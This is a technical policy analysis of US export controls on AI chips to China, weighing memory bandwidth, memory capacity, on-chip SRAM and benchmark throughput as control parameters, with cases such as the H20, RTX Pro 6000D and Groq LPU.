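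The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argued in April 2025 that the H20 was 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. That figure is close to the ratio of the chips' bandwidths, but the table shows that it can't hold for inference in general. IFP's case for controlling the H20 also relied on newer uses of inference, such as generating synthetic data to train other models and letting a model practise on problems during reinforcement learning. These uses don't need immediate replies, so an operator can run large batches, which favours the H100.

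### Longer conversations favour bandwidth

The calculation so far leaves out the key-value cache, the stored results that the chip reads back for each conversation. Because conversations in a batch don't share these reads, Patel and Singh conclude that this part of decode remains limited by bandwidth at any batch size.

The calculated 16-bit cache for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, is 1.3 gigabytes after about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes after 128,000. When each user's memory traffic includes the 4,000-token cache, the H100 overtakes the H20 at well over 100 users instead of 44, because it needs a much larger batch to make use of its arithmetic units. At 32,000 tokens, each user's cache is nearly 11 gigabytes. Neither chip then reaches its arithmetic limit however many users it serves, and the H20 stays 19 percent ahead.

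This restores some of IFP's argument, since models that reason at length before answering produce long sequences. Memory bandwidth predicts decode speed well for small batches or long conversations, while TPP predicts it better for large batches of short conversations. Anyone setting a fixed threshold on either metric therefore has to assume a typical mix of these workloads.

### The April 2025 licence requirement

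On 9 April 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. NVIDIA said in a securities filing that the requirement also covered "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also applied to AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips. NVIDIA (2025) later told investors that it had taken a charge of $4.5 billion for H20 inventory and purchase commitments.

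The government's stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China. US rules already restricted exports for that purpose, and they define a supercomputer by its operation count and physical volume. IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s would be enough to meet that definition. The legal grounds for the requirement therefore still relied on an operation count, even though bandwidth determined which chips it covered.

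The government informed companies directly, which let it act without amending ECCN 3A090 but left outsiders unsure of the limit. Nvidia's description suggests a memory bandwidth limit of about 4,000 gigabytes per second, which is the H20's bandwidth. CP24 gives a limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second for the restrictions laid out that April. The 1,400 figure also appears in two bills, the GAIN AI Act, whose text the Senate Banking Committee published, and the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Both would combine it with limits on other specifications.

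By the time the government reversed its position on the H20 in July 2025, IFP had proposed two lasting rules. One would restrict any data-centre chip that shares a package with a type of HBM that already needs a licence when sold alone. The other would add memory bandwidth to TPP and performance density as a control parameter. IFP noted that the first would reuse existing definitions and that the second would be easier to update. The second would also cover chips without HBM, such as Nvidia's next product for China.

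### A card with 1,398 gigabytes per second

Nvidia began shipping the RTX Pro 6000D to China in September 2025. It is a version of the RTX Pro 6000, a professional graphics card that heise online's *Cat and mouse* lists among possible bases for the Chinese design. Both cards use GDDR, a fast kind of DRAM that sits in separate chips around the processor. CP24 puts the 6000D's memory bandwidth at 1,398 gigabytes per second, 2 below the reported limit.

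Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* reports that the RTX 6000D has four fewer memory chips than the original card, which lowers its capacity from 96 to 84 gigabytes and narrows the connection to the processor. It also has 17 percent fewer cores. Removing an eighth of the memory would alone have cut bandwidth from about 1,792 gigabytes per second to about 1,568. The RTX 6000D's bandwidth is about 1,400, so Nvidia must also have slowed the remaining chips by about 11 percent.

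The 6000D resembles the earlier redesigns just below a threshold, but this time the buyer lost bandwidth needed for decode. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the 6000D's bandwidth allows about 20 tokens per second for a single user, against 57 for the H20. At CP24's price of about $7,000, each gigabyte per second of bandwidth costs $5, compared with $2.50 to $3 for an H20. Matching one H20's bandwidth would take three 6000Ds, which would cost roughly twice as much as the H20 and would have to exchange partial results.

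Demand was weak. Buyers told Reuters that the card was expensive for what it did and that in tests it lagged behind the RTX 5090, a gaming card available on the grey market for less than half the price. But this doesn't clearly show that the limit worked. Tom's Hardware suggests that the real cause may have been China's decision to stop its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia chips. It also notes that Nvidia had published no formal specifications for the card, so outsiders could not confirm the 1,398 figure from a datasheet.

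### The legal definition

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security set a limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second on "total DRAM bandwidth" for case-by-case review. It defined this as the combined bandwidth between an integrated circuit and all its DRAM. The total includes HBM inside the package and memory such as GDDR outside it, so a manufacturer can't avoid the limit by changing the type of DRAM.

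Some chips also reach memory through a connection to another device, such as a neighbouring processor with its own DRAM. This connection could count towards either total DRAM bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, and two notes prevent an exporter from counting it twice or leaving it out. Bandwidth that the exporter has included in interconnect bandwidth does not count towards total DRAM bandwidth. Any other bandwidth to DRAM must count towards that total, wherever the memory is.

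Suppose a chip has 5,000 gigabytes per second of HBM bandwidth and a separate 1,800 gigabyte-per-second link to a pool of DRAM elsewhere in the server. If the link counts as interconnect, the chip's total DRAM bandwidth is 5,000 and it meets the condition. If the link counts as memory, the total is 6,800 and the chip fails. The notes are sound as accounting, but the January rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, so a manufacturer would have a reason to put memory behind such a link. The manufacturer has no such choice with HBM in the package, because the rule's definition of interconnect bandwidth excludes connections within a package. A limit on the sum of memory and interconnect bandwidth, which both bills include, would make the choice irrelevant.

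The new measure distinguishes between chips with the same TPP. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but Tom's Hardware gives its memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes per second. The higher bandwidth raises the single-user limit for the 70-billion-parameter model from 48 to 69 tokens per second. AMD's MI325X, at 6 terabytes per second and a TPP of 20,800, narrowly meets both conditions for case-by-case review.

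The January limit affects only the review of licence applications, so it still doesn't restrict a chip like the H20. A manufacturer could double the H20's bandwidth to 8,000 gigabytes per second without bringing it under 3A090. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire describes TPP and memory bandwidth as the two parameters that American controls use to ban exports of AI chips to China, but 3A090's thresholds include only TPP.

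### Controlling HBM by its density

A separate control, 3A090.c, covers HBM that has not yet been attached to a processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced it to slow China's production of its own AI chips, which relied on imported HBM. Without fast memory, a Chinese manufacturer could build a processor with a high TPP but be unable to supply it with data fast enough to use its full capacity.

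BIS set the limit per unit of area, at 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, because a limit on a stack's total bandwidth would have been easy to avoid. If the limit were 500 gigabytes per second per stack, a supplier could replace one stack of 800 gigabytes per second with two of 400, each half the size. A chip designer could fit both in the same space and get the same bandwidth. Each small stack has the same bandwidth per square millimetre as the large one, so this substitution does not avoid a limit based on area.

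A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100 and H20, supplies up to 819 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres, or about 7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A GDDR7 chip of the kind on recent graphics cards supplies about 112 gigabytes per second from a package of roughly 170 square millimetres, or about 0.7 per square millimetre. The threshold of 2 therefore separates HBM from other memory by a wide margin. BIS said in 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. BIS also created a licence exception that allows American and allied companies to ship HBM below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre for packaging, provided they meet conditions such as tracking how many units come back.

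One weakness is that the exporter has to divide the bandwidth of a packaged stack by the area of the package. On a literal reading, an HBM3 stack in a package of more than 410 square millimetres would score below 2. The buyer could try to remove the stack after export.

Another reported route was the exclusion for HBM packaged with a processor. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM to very simple processors in late 2024 and early 2025 so that buyers in China could easily remove it. SemiAnalysis has since judged from the companies' revenues that the practice stopped. A limit on total DRAM bandwidth for finished chips would make this harder, because a simple processor with several fast HBM stacks would exceed it despite its low TPP.

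### Getting round a bandwidth limit

A manufacturer can lower memory bandwidth by slowing the memory's clock, fitting fewer memory chips or disabling an HBM stack. If the change is permanent, decode speed falls in proportion wherever memory bandwidth limits it. An H20 with three of its six stacks permanently disconnected would have 2,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and produce at most 29 tokens per second for a single user, half its original limit. It is therefore hard for a manufacturer to get below a bandwidth threshold without slowing this kind of decode.

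A reversible change is more of a problem. Software on the card usually sets the memory clock, and if the 6000D's memory chips can run at the original card's speed, someone who broke the software's protection could raise the card's bandwidth from 1,398 to about 1,568. The January definition does not specify whether to use the speed as shipped or the highest speed a user could restore. BIS noted in its 2024 rule that it treats keys that unlock dormant features differently across product categories, and it left those policies unchanged. A memory bandwidth threshold in 3A090 would need an explicit rule on this, as the 2022 limit on interconnect had.

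Prefill and training depend much less on memory bandwidth. An H100 with its memory slowed to 1,398 gigabytes per second would need to perform about 1,400 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Prefill on a 4,000-token prompt performs about 8,000 operations per byte of weights, so the slower memory would not slow it down, ignoring other traffic. A limit on bandwidth without one on TPP would therefore let a manufacturer sell a powerful training chip with cheap memory.

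Larger batches reduce the effect on decode too. The same hypothetical H100 could produce only 20 tokens per second for one user, but if conversations were short, it could serve 106 users at that speed and match the H20's maximum total of 2,114 tokens per second. The limit would therefore hurt a service that needs fast replies far more than a company generating training data overnight.

Users can also reduce the amount of data read for each token. Patel and Singh describe GPTQ, a method that compresses weights to 3 or 4 bits with minimal loss of accuracy. At 4 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 35 gigabytes, and the 6000D's limit for one user rises from 20 to 40 tokens per second. Some models use only part of their weights for each token. Mixtral uses 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights, so at 8 bits the 6000D's limit would be about 108 tokens per second. That advantage shrinks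 in a batch, because different users' tokens use different parts of the model.

Model designers have also been shrinking the key-value cache. GPT-3, from 2020, would need a cache of 19.3 gigabytes after about 4,000 tokens, nearly 15 times as much as Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, stores the cache in compressed form, which shrinks it by roughly a further factor of ten compared with the original design.

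These methods don't change the ranking of two chips limited by memory bandwidth, since the owner of an H20 can use them too and get the same proportional gain. But they do weaken a fixed threshold. If a regulator chose 1,400 gigabytes per second to keep large models slow, 4-bit weights would undo half of that restriction without any change to the chip.

### What a laboratory would measure

An examiner can calculate peak bandwidth by multiplying the number of data wires between the processor and its memory by the rate at which each wire carries bits. The RTX 5090 has 512 wires that each carry 28 gigabits per second, which gives 1,792 gigabytes per second after dividing by 8 to convert bits to bytes. The examiner can confirm the number of wires and the supplier's rated speed for the memory by opening the card and identifying its memory chips.

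A laboratory can also time the memory directly by running a short program that repeatedly reads or copies a block of data, then dividing the bytes moved by the time taken. The block has to be much larger than the processor's SRAM, or the program will measure the SRAM instead. This test needs far less tuning than a language model, so two laboratories are much more likely to agree on the result.

The timed figure is usually somewhat below the calculated peak because DRAM has to pause to refresh its contents and to switch between reading and writing. A card with a peak of 1,450 gigabytes per second might measure 1,350. The January definition does not say which figure counts. Using the peak would be consistent with TPP and would leave less room for argument, and the timed figure could be used to check that the manufacturer had not understated the peak.

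For shipments under the January rule, an independent American laboratory must confirm that each chip's total DRAM bandwidth is at or below the figure in the licence application. The laboratory tests a sample that it chooses from each batch. A chip that tests slow may still have a faster setting that the laboratory did not find. The rule partly addresses this by requiring the applicant to explain any changes to the chip model's specifications since its launch, which should reveal a lower memory clock or a missing memory stack.

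### The objection about graphics cards

Fast memory is also useful for graphics, so a bandwidth limit can cover products that were not built for AI. Nvidia said the GAIN AI Act would restrict competition in any industry that uses "mainstream computing chips", according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. In a letter to congressional leaders, Semiconductor Industry Association president Neuffer (2025) objected that the bill would extend controls to chips that then needed no licence, such as those in gaming consoles, and would freeze thresholds that were already out of date.

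High-end graphics cards are a better example for the bandwidth limit than consoles. The PlayStation 5 has a memory bandwidth of 448 gigabytes per second, less than a third of the proposed 1,400. Gaming graphics cards crossed that limit in a single generation, from about 1,008 gigabytes per second in the RTX 4090 of 2022 to 1,792 in the RTX 5090 of 2025. Neuffer's point about freezing also has some force here, because the published text of the GAIN AI Act would not let BIS add new technical parameters until 36 months after the law took effect.

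Supporters can reply that both bills exempt such cards. ExecutiveGov reports that the GAIN AI Act's licensing requirements would not apply to chips "not designed or marketed for data centers", and the AI OVERWATCH Act has a similar exclusion. A gaming card could therefore exceed 1,400 gigabytes per second and remain outside the control, as many gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800 do under 3A090.

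The April 2025 requirement may have had no such exemption. A leak that June, which 3DTested reproduced, described a new version of the RTX 5090 for China with 384 memory wires instead of 512. At 28 gigabits per second each, that gives 1,344 gigabytes per second, again just under 1,400. Nvidia released a card with this specification in August 2025 as the RTX 5090 D v2. Nvidia would have had little reason to cut a gaming card's memory this way unless it believed the limit applied.

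An exemption for gaming cards also weakens the control, because data centres can use cards marketed for gaming. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, outperformed the 6000D in Chinese buyers' own AI tests. The RTX 5090 needs a licence anyway because its TPP is above 4,800, but a future card with a lower TPP and equally fast memory would not. A bandwidth limit with this exemption would therefore miss some chips that are as useful for decode as those it covers.

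## Memory capacity and chips that keep data on the processor

Memory capacity is the amount of data a chip can hold, in gigabytes. Bandwidth limits how fast a chip can read a model's weights, but the weights have to fit in memory first.

### What capacity limits

If a model's weights don't fit on one chip, the operator has to split them among several, and the chips must exchange partial results for every token. Memory not used by the weights holds the key-value caches, so it limits how many conversations the chip can serve at once and how long they can get.

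The H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the H200 has 141. They have the same TPP, and the H200 has 43 percent more bandwidth. The 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits leaves 10 gigabytes free on an H100, enough for seven conversations of 4,000 tokens if their caches are the size of Llama 3 70B's. It leaves 71 gigabytes free on an H200, enough for about 50. With memory full, the roofline bound allows the H100 about 300 tokens per second in total and the H200 about 1,800, a sixfold difference that could not be predicted from TPP or bandwidth.

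The difference shrinks when an operator joins several chips. Eight H100s need only one copy of the weights between them, which leaves 570 gigabytes, enough for more than 400 conversations. Eight H200s could produce only about 1.5 times as many tokens as eight H100s, close to the ratio of their bandwidths. Capacity per chip therefore predicts the performance of a machine with one or two chips much better than that of a large data centre.

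### Fitting a model with 2.8 trillion weights

In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model for anyone to download, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. The parameters take up 5,600 gigabytes at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, or 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each.

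| Chip | Memory (GB) | Chips needed at 16 bits | Chips needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 | 70 | 18 |
| RTX Pro 6000D | 84 | 67 | 17 |
| H20 | 96 | 59 | 15 |
| H200 | 141 | 40 | 10 |
| MI325X | 256 | 22 | 6 |

These minimums leave little or no room for conversations. Real files are also somewhat larger, because 4-bit formats store extra scaling factors and usually keep some weights at higher precision. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, lists the model's predecessor, which also has 2.8 trillion parameters, as a 1.56-terabyte download. That is about 4.5 bits per weight, and holding it in memory would take 20 H100s.

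Storing each of a model's weights in 4 bits instead of 16 reduces the number of chips needed to hold the model by more than replacing every H100 with an MI325X does. Compression could therefore undermine a capacity threshold meant to keep large models off a chip, as it can a bandwidth threshold.

A limit on memory capacity would also be easy to design around, and would cost buyers money without restricting what they could do. An HBM stack's bandwidth depends on the wires at its base, so a stack with half the layers can have half the capacity and the same bandwidth. If Nvidia sold an H100 with 40 gigabytes, a buyer would need 35 of them instead of 18 standard H100s to hold Kimi K3.1 Pro at 4 bits, but the 35 would have nearly twice the combined bandwidth and arithmetic throughput.

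A capacity limit would also cover some slow hardware. In *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, Yuan and Long (2026) argue for a card from the company Skymizer that joins eight simple chips to 512 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. The card can hold DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, at 4 bits. It has more memory per card than anything in the table, but only a quarter of an H100's memory bandwidth and about 3 percent of its 16-bit arithmetic speed.

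### Easy to count, easy to change

An examiner who opens a card to check its bandwidth can work out its capacity from the same memory chips. The RTX Pro 6000D, for example, has 28 chips of 3 gigabytes each. A laboratory can confirm the capacity with a program that writes a different number to every address and reads them all back. The test needs no tuning, and two laboratories should get the same answer.

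Memory capacity is difficult to use as a criterion because the same processor can be sold with different amounts of memory. Nvidia uses one processor design in both the RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes, and the RTX Pro 6000, which has 96. Apple used to sell its Mac Studio desktop computer with up to 512 gigabytes, but Yuan and Long report that it withdrew every option above 96 during the 2026 memory shortage. A regulator would have to classify each configuration separately or rate the processor by the most memory it could support.

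Owners can also add memory after the sale. Chinese workshops have converted Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti gaming card from 11 gigabytes to 22 by replacing each 1-gigabyte memory chip with a 2-gigabyte one. They have also doubled the RTX 4090's memory from 24 gigabytes to 48 by moving its processor to a new circuit board with memory chips on both sides. The modified cards need firmware that supports the extra memory. Their TPP stays the same, and so does their bandwidth if the memory runs at its original speed, because the number of data wires hasn't changed. A 24-gigabyte card that passed a capacity test at export could therefore hold a model twice as large a few weeks later.

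Rating a card by the most memory it could support would deal with this in principle, but larger memory chips may appear after the card is classified. Critics made the same objection in 2000 to rating computers by processors that a customer might add later. HBM is a smaller problem because it sits inside the processor's package, and adding a stack would require specialised packaging equipment.

Some chips can also use memory elsewhere in a server. Each server for Groq's first AI processor has eight of these processors and 1,000 gigabytes of DRAM, which the processors reach through the host computer. That is 125 gigabytes per processor, more than an H100 has. But the link to the DRAM carries only about 32 gigabytes per second, so reading 70 gigabytes of weights would take more than two seconds per token. Groq uses this memory to store the caches of earlier prompts, which avoids a lot of prefill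 if a user sends the same text again. A rule that counted the DRAM in full would treat this slow memory as equal to HBM.

In its January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security avoids part of the problem by asking for "copackaged DRAM capacity", which excludes memory elsewhere in the server. The laboratory that tests each shipment must also check this figure, but the Bureau sets no limit on it and doesn't define it, though it does define the two kinds of bandwidth. The figure for an RTX Pro 6000D would presumably be zero, because its GDDR is outside the package.

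### Chips that keep the weights in SRAM

Groq, an American start-up whose technology Nvidia licensed in late 2025, designed its language processing unit (LPU) without any HBM. The first version has 230 megabytes of SRAM, about 0.3 percent of an H100's memory. Its DRAM bandwidth is zero, or tiny if the link to the host computer counts.

LPUs can still serve large models, because an operator can chain hundreds or thousands of them together. In *SHIP*, Bitar, Vellora Vayalapra and colleagues describe how they did this for Groq's public cloud service. Software divides the model's layers into consecutive parts and assigns each part to a group of neighbouring chips, which keep its weights in their SRAM. The chips in a group share the arithmetic for a token, combine their results and pass them to the next group. The first group can then start on another user's token. Each server has eight chips,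 all directly linked to one another, and connects to the four servers before it and the four after it.

This is fast because each chip has little to read. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes once. According to Bitar and colleagues' figures, an LPU reads its SRAM at about 18.4 terabytes per second, so it can read all 230 megabytes in about 12 microseconds. Even if a token had to pass through 95 groups in turn, the reading would take about 1.2 milliseconds in total. The chips also have to exchange results at every step, but one transfer takes 300 nanoseconds, compared with 1 to 10 microseconds for typical exchanges between GPUs (graphics processors such as the H100).

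Running a large model from SRAM takes many chips. Groq typically ran gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, on 576 LPUs. Together they have about 132 gigabytes of SRAM, less than two H100s have in HBM, and the weights left about 70 gigabytes for caches. For a test with Qwen3-235B, a larger Chinese model, Bitar and colleagues used 1,520 chips in 95 groups of 16, which could serve up to 380 conversations at once. Each user got tokens considerably faster than from a system of eight B200s, a newer Nvidia GPU than the H100. The limit had shifted from memory bandwidth to capacity, and long conversations reduced total output because their caches filled the SRAM.

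Nvidia's successor, the Groq 3 LPU, is far more powerful. Nvidia lists 500 megabytes of SRAM per chip, read at 150 terabytes per second, and sells the chips in racks of 256. Holding Kimi K3.1 Pro would take 2,800 chips (11 racks) at 4 bits or 11,200 chips (44 racks) at 16 bits. Nvidia intends the LPUs to share each decoding step with its Rubin GPUs, whose HBM can hold the caches, so this arrangement needs fewer LPUs. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,400 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters. One H100 could give a single user at most 108 tokens per second on a model of that size at 8 bits, though the Groq 3 system would have needed at least 62 chips to hold the model at that precision.

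The Groq 3's SRAM bandwidth is 23 times the January limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second, but that limit applies only to DRAM. Even if the chip's full 2,500 gigabytes per second of bandwidth to other chips counted as DRAM bandwidth, the chip would be well below the limit. A memory capacity threshold would also miss the chip, since many phones have more than ten times as much memory.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin With Groq’s LPX to Break Into Inference* gives the chip's peak as 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore about 9,600, twice the main threshold in ECCN 3A090.

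A later design might be harder to control. The Groq 3 can perform eight operations for each byte it reads from SRAM, while 8-bit decode for a single user needs two. A manufacturer could therefore remove three quarters of the arithmetic units, reducing TPP to about 2,400, without lowering the roofline bound for that user. If it removed slightly more units and made the die larger than about 750 square millimetres, the chip would fall outside 3A090. The H20 similarly kept its HBM bandwidth while its arithmetic capacity was reduced, but this chip would have nearly 40 times the H20's bandwidth.

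### The reported sales to China

In March 2026 Reuters reported that Nvidia was preparing Groq chips for sale in China. One source said the chips were not downgraded or made specifically for China but could be adapted to work with other systems, according to The Standard's *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market*, which carried the story. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the story "totally false", according to an update to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq inferencing* (2026).

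The technology news site The Information published a more detailed account on 20 August, citing two Nvidia employees. It said that Nvidia would begin small shipments by the end of the year and that several Chinese customers had already placed orders. According to the summary of that account in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*, Nvidia had kept the same silicon as in the ordinary Groq 3 because it already complied with US export rules, but had rewritten the software so that the LPU could work with processors available in China. The LPU is usually paired with Vera Rubin, which cannot be sold there.

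Nvidia again said the reporting was incorrect. AsiaOne's *Nvidia denies report it is rolling out China AI chip by year-end* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company had no LPU sales in China "today" and "no China-specific LPU product in our roadmap". Tom's Hardware notes that this was narrower than Huang's denial in March. An unmodified chip would arguably not be China-specific, so the second statement doesn't rule out what The Information described. The claim that sales took place comes from anonymous sources, and Nvidia disputes it.

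The claim that the chip fell within US rules also needs qualifying, because with a TPP of 9,600 it would need a licence for China. The employees may have meant that it is within the limits on TPP and total DRAM bandwidth for case-by-case review. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security says in the rule's summary that it covers chips commercially available in the United States when the rule was published in January 2026, and Nvidia announced the Groq 3 in March. The regulatory text itself does not repeat this condition, so it is unclear whether an application for the Groq 3 would qualify.

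### Bandwidth to wherever the weights are

A regulator could try to cover SRAM-based chips by limiting the rate at which a chip's arithmetic units can read whatever memory holds the model's weights. An H100 would still score 3.35 terabytes per second, because it keeps a large model's weights in HBM. A Groq 3 would score 150 terabytes per second. The roofline bound applies to both kinds of memory, so this measure would predict single-user decode speed better than DRAM bandwidth alone.

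But where the weights are stored depends on the model and the software. AMD's MI325X has 256 megabytes of on-chip cache with a peak bandwidth of about 17 terabytes per second, close to the first LPU's SRAM in both size and speed, so the examiner could not tell the two chips apart from their SRAM specifications. With a large model, however, the MI325X reads the weights from HBM at 6 terabytes per second, while the LPU reads them from SRAM. A rule could count SRAM only if software can control what is stored there, which would exclude caches that the hardware fills automatically. That would separate these two chips, but some processors let programmers use the same SRAM either way.

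SRAM bandwidth is also harder to define than DRAM bandwidth. An examiner can count the wires between DRAM and the processor, but SRAM is split into many small blocks across the processor, each supplying nearby circuits. Groq's datasheet advertised up to 80 terabytes per second for the first LPU, more than four times the 18.4 implied by Bitar and colleagues. The higher figure is probably the total bandwidth of all the memory blocks, and the lower one the total for the internal lanes that carry data to the arithmetic units. Yuan and Long warn that total SRAM bandwidth is "not directly comparable to DRAM". A wider definition that covered SRAM would have to specify where on the chip to measure bandwidth, and to check the result a laboratory would need the manufacturer's design documents or a carefully written test program.

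The definition doesn't work at all when the same device stores the weights and computes with them. In an analog grid, the cells that store the weights also do the multiplication, so the weights don't travel. Some experimental memory chips instead have small arithmetic circuits beside each block of DRAM. The data never leaves the memory chip, but the weights still travel a short distance, so one can at least state a rate.

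In the earlier example, the chip reads a grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns 100 million times a second. If each cell stores an 8-bit weight, the grid's capacity is 1 megabyte. Its bandwidth is harder to state because it depends on what counts as moving data. It could be zero, because no weight ever moves. If only the data entering and leaving the grid counts, at one byte per row and column, the bandwidth is 0.2 terabytes per second. If each reading counts as fetching all million weights, it is 100 terabytes per second.

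Only the last figure reflects how much work the grid does, and it is an operation count in different units. At one byte per weight, 100 terabytes per second is the same as 100 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, the rate used to calculate the grid's TPP of 1,600. If an examiner decided that the cells were accurate to only 4 bits, both the bandwidth and the TPP would halve.

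## Delivered throughput on reference workloads

Memory bandwidth and TPP are both uncertain for an analog grid because they describe what happens inside a chip. A regulator could instead measure delivered throughput, the useful output per second that hardware achieves on a reference workload, which is a fixed task with stated conditions. For language models, the usual unit is tokens per second per chip.

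### The conditions behind a score

The basic calculation is

throughput per chip = output tokens ÷ (seconds × number of chips).

A throughput result means little unless the test conditions specify the model, the precision of its weights, the lengths of the prompts and answers, an accuracy floor and a latency limit. For example, a rule could cover any chip that produces at least 500 output tokens per second on a named model with 4-bit weights, 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers. It could count only runs in which the model keeps at least 99 percent of its normal accuracy, starts each answer within 2 seconds and then gives every user at least 20 tokens per second.

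vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck*, published in September 2026, shows why a score needs these conditions. vLLM is open-source software for running language models, and the article describes how engineers tuned it for AMD's MI355X, a data-centre chip. At one stage, they ran prefill and decode on separate groups of chips, and an error corrupted the caches passing between them. Throughput looked healthy, but the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell to about 0.08 percent. Without an accuracy floor, this nonsense would have counted as output.

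Another arrangement processed 2,085 tokens per second per chip, counting both prompt and output tokens, but the median user waited 223 seconds for the first token. With 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, counting all tokens gives a score about nine times as high as counting output alone.

Throughput also depends heavily on the workload. With short prompts, the MI355X eventually produced 943 output tokens per second on a 4-bit version of the model MiniMax M3. On a replay of long coding sessions, it produced 127, although that test also had fewer requests in progress per chip.

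### How one condition changes the ranking

Adding users to a batch produces more tokens in total, but each user gets them more slowly. The test's latency limit therefore limits the batch size. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes one configuration in which raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the total per chip from about 5,900 to 200.

SemiAnalysis also compared two Nvidia chips on GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model. The B200 ran TileRT, software that serves one user at a time as fast as possible. The newer GB300 ran conventional software. With 8,000-token prompts, the B200 gave its user 340 tokens per second, and the GB300 reached at most 181.

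| Minimum speed per user (tokens per second) | B200 with TileRT: total tokens per second per chip | GB300 with conventional software: total tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 160 | 240 |
| 200 | 160 | Cannot qualify |

The GB300 ranks first with a minimum of 150 but has no valid score with a minimum of 200. Much of the difference comes from the software, so a regulator would be wrong to read the second row as a ranking of the chips.

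Precision can also change which chip is faster. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared the B200 with the MI355X, which has a slightly higher peak arithmetic speed. With 8-bit weights and similar software, the MI355X was slightly ahead at some medium speeds per user and slightly behind at the lowest and highest speeds. With 4-bit weights, the B200 was clearly faster when prefill and decode ran on separate chips, because AMD's software did not combine 4-bit weights well with that separation.

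The choice of model had a similar effect in the September 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), Nvidia's GB300 led on gpt-oss-120B in systems of 8 and 72 chips, while AMD's hardware beat Nvidia's GB200 on Llama 2 70B.

A chip's score also depends on the system it is installed in. The GB200 and the B200 have nearly the same processor, but Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks that join 72 of them with fast connections, while a typical B200 server joins eight. Patel and colleagues found that each GB200 produced almost three times as many tokens as each B200 at 60 tokens per second per user. At 130, the GB200 had almost no advantage, because the batches at that speed were small enough to fit easily within one B200 server. A per-chip threshold would have to specify the size of the system, because the same processor could exceed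 the threshold in one system and fall below it in another.

The difference from an H100 was much larger. At 75 tokens per second per user, each GB200 delivered up to 55 times the throughput of an H100, although it has only about 2.5 times the TPP and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. The ratio is probably this large because the H100 system was close to its maximum speed per user, so it could serve only tiny batches. The ratio would be smaller at a lower speed per user.

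### Measured results for the H20 and H100

The roofline bound suggests that the H20 is slightly faster than the H100 for small batches and much slower for large batches of short conversations. Two published tests on DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter design give some evidence about large batches.

In May 2025, the developers of SGLang, an open-source alternative to vLLM, ran DeepSeek-V3 on 12 servers with eight H100s each. In September 2025, engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group used SGLang to run DeepSeek-R1, which has the same design, on servers with eight H20s each. Both teams ran prefill and decode on separate servers.

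| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt length (tokens) | 2,000 | 4,096 |
| Prefill: input tokens per second per server | 52,300 | 16,500 |
| Prefill: input tokens per second per chip | 6,540 | 2,060 |
| Decode: output tokens per second per server | 22,300 | 5,700 |
| Decode: output tokens per second per chip | 2,790 | 710 |

The H100 was 3.2 times as fast as the H20 at prefill and 3.9 times as fast at decode. Neither datasheet metric predicts this well, since the H100 has 6.7 times the TPP and 16 percent less bandwidth. The comparison was not controlled, however. The longer prompts slowed the H20's decode because it had more cached data to read for each token, and the two teams had different numbers of servers and different latency targets. The tests support the view that the H100 is well ahead for large batches, but they provide little evidence about a service with few users, where the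 H20 should do best.

### How MLPerf specifies and checks a result

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, runs MLPerf. Companies test their own systems and submit the results, usually twice a year for inference. In the closed division, which is meant for comparing hardware, they must all use the same model and test data. They may compress the weights, but the model must keep most of its original accuracy, typically 99 percent.

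The rules also fix how requests arrive. In the offline scenario, all requests are available at the start and there is no latency limit. In the server scenario, a standard program sends requests at random intervals, and almost all answers must meet latency limits. For Llama 2 70B, the first token must arrive within 2 seconds, and later tokens must average no more than 200 milliseconds each. A stricter interactive scenario reduces these limits to 450 and 40 milliseconds.

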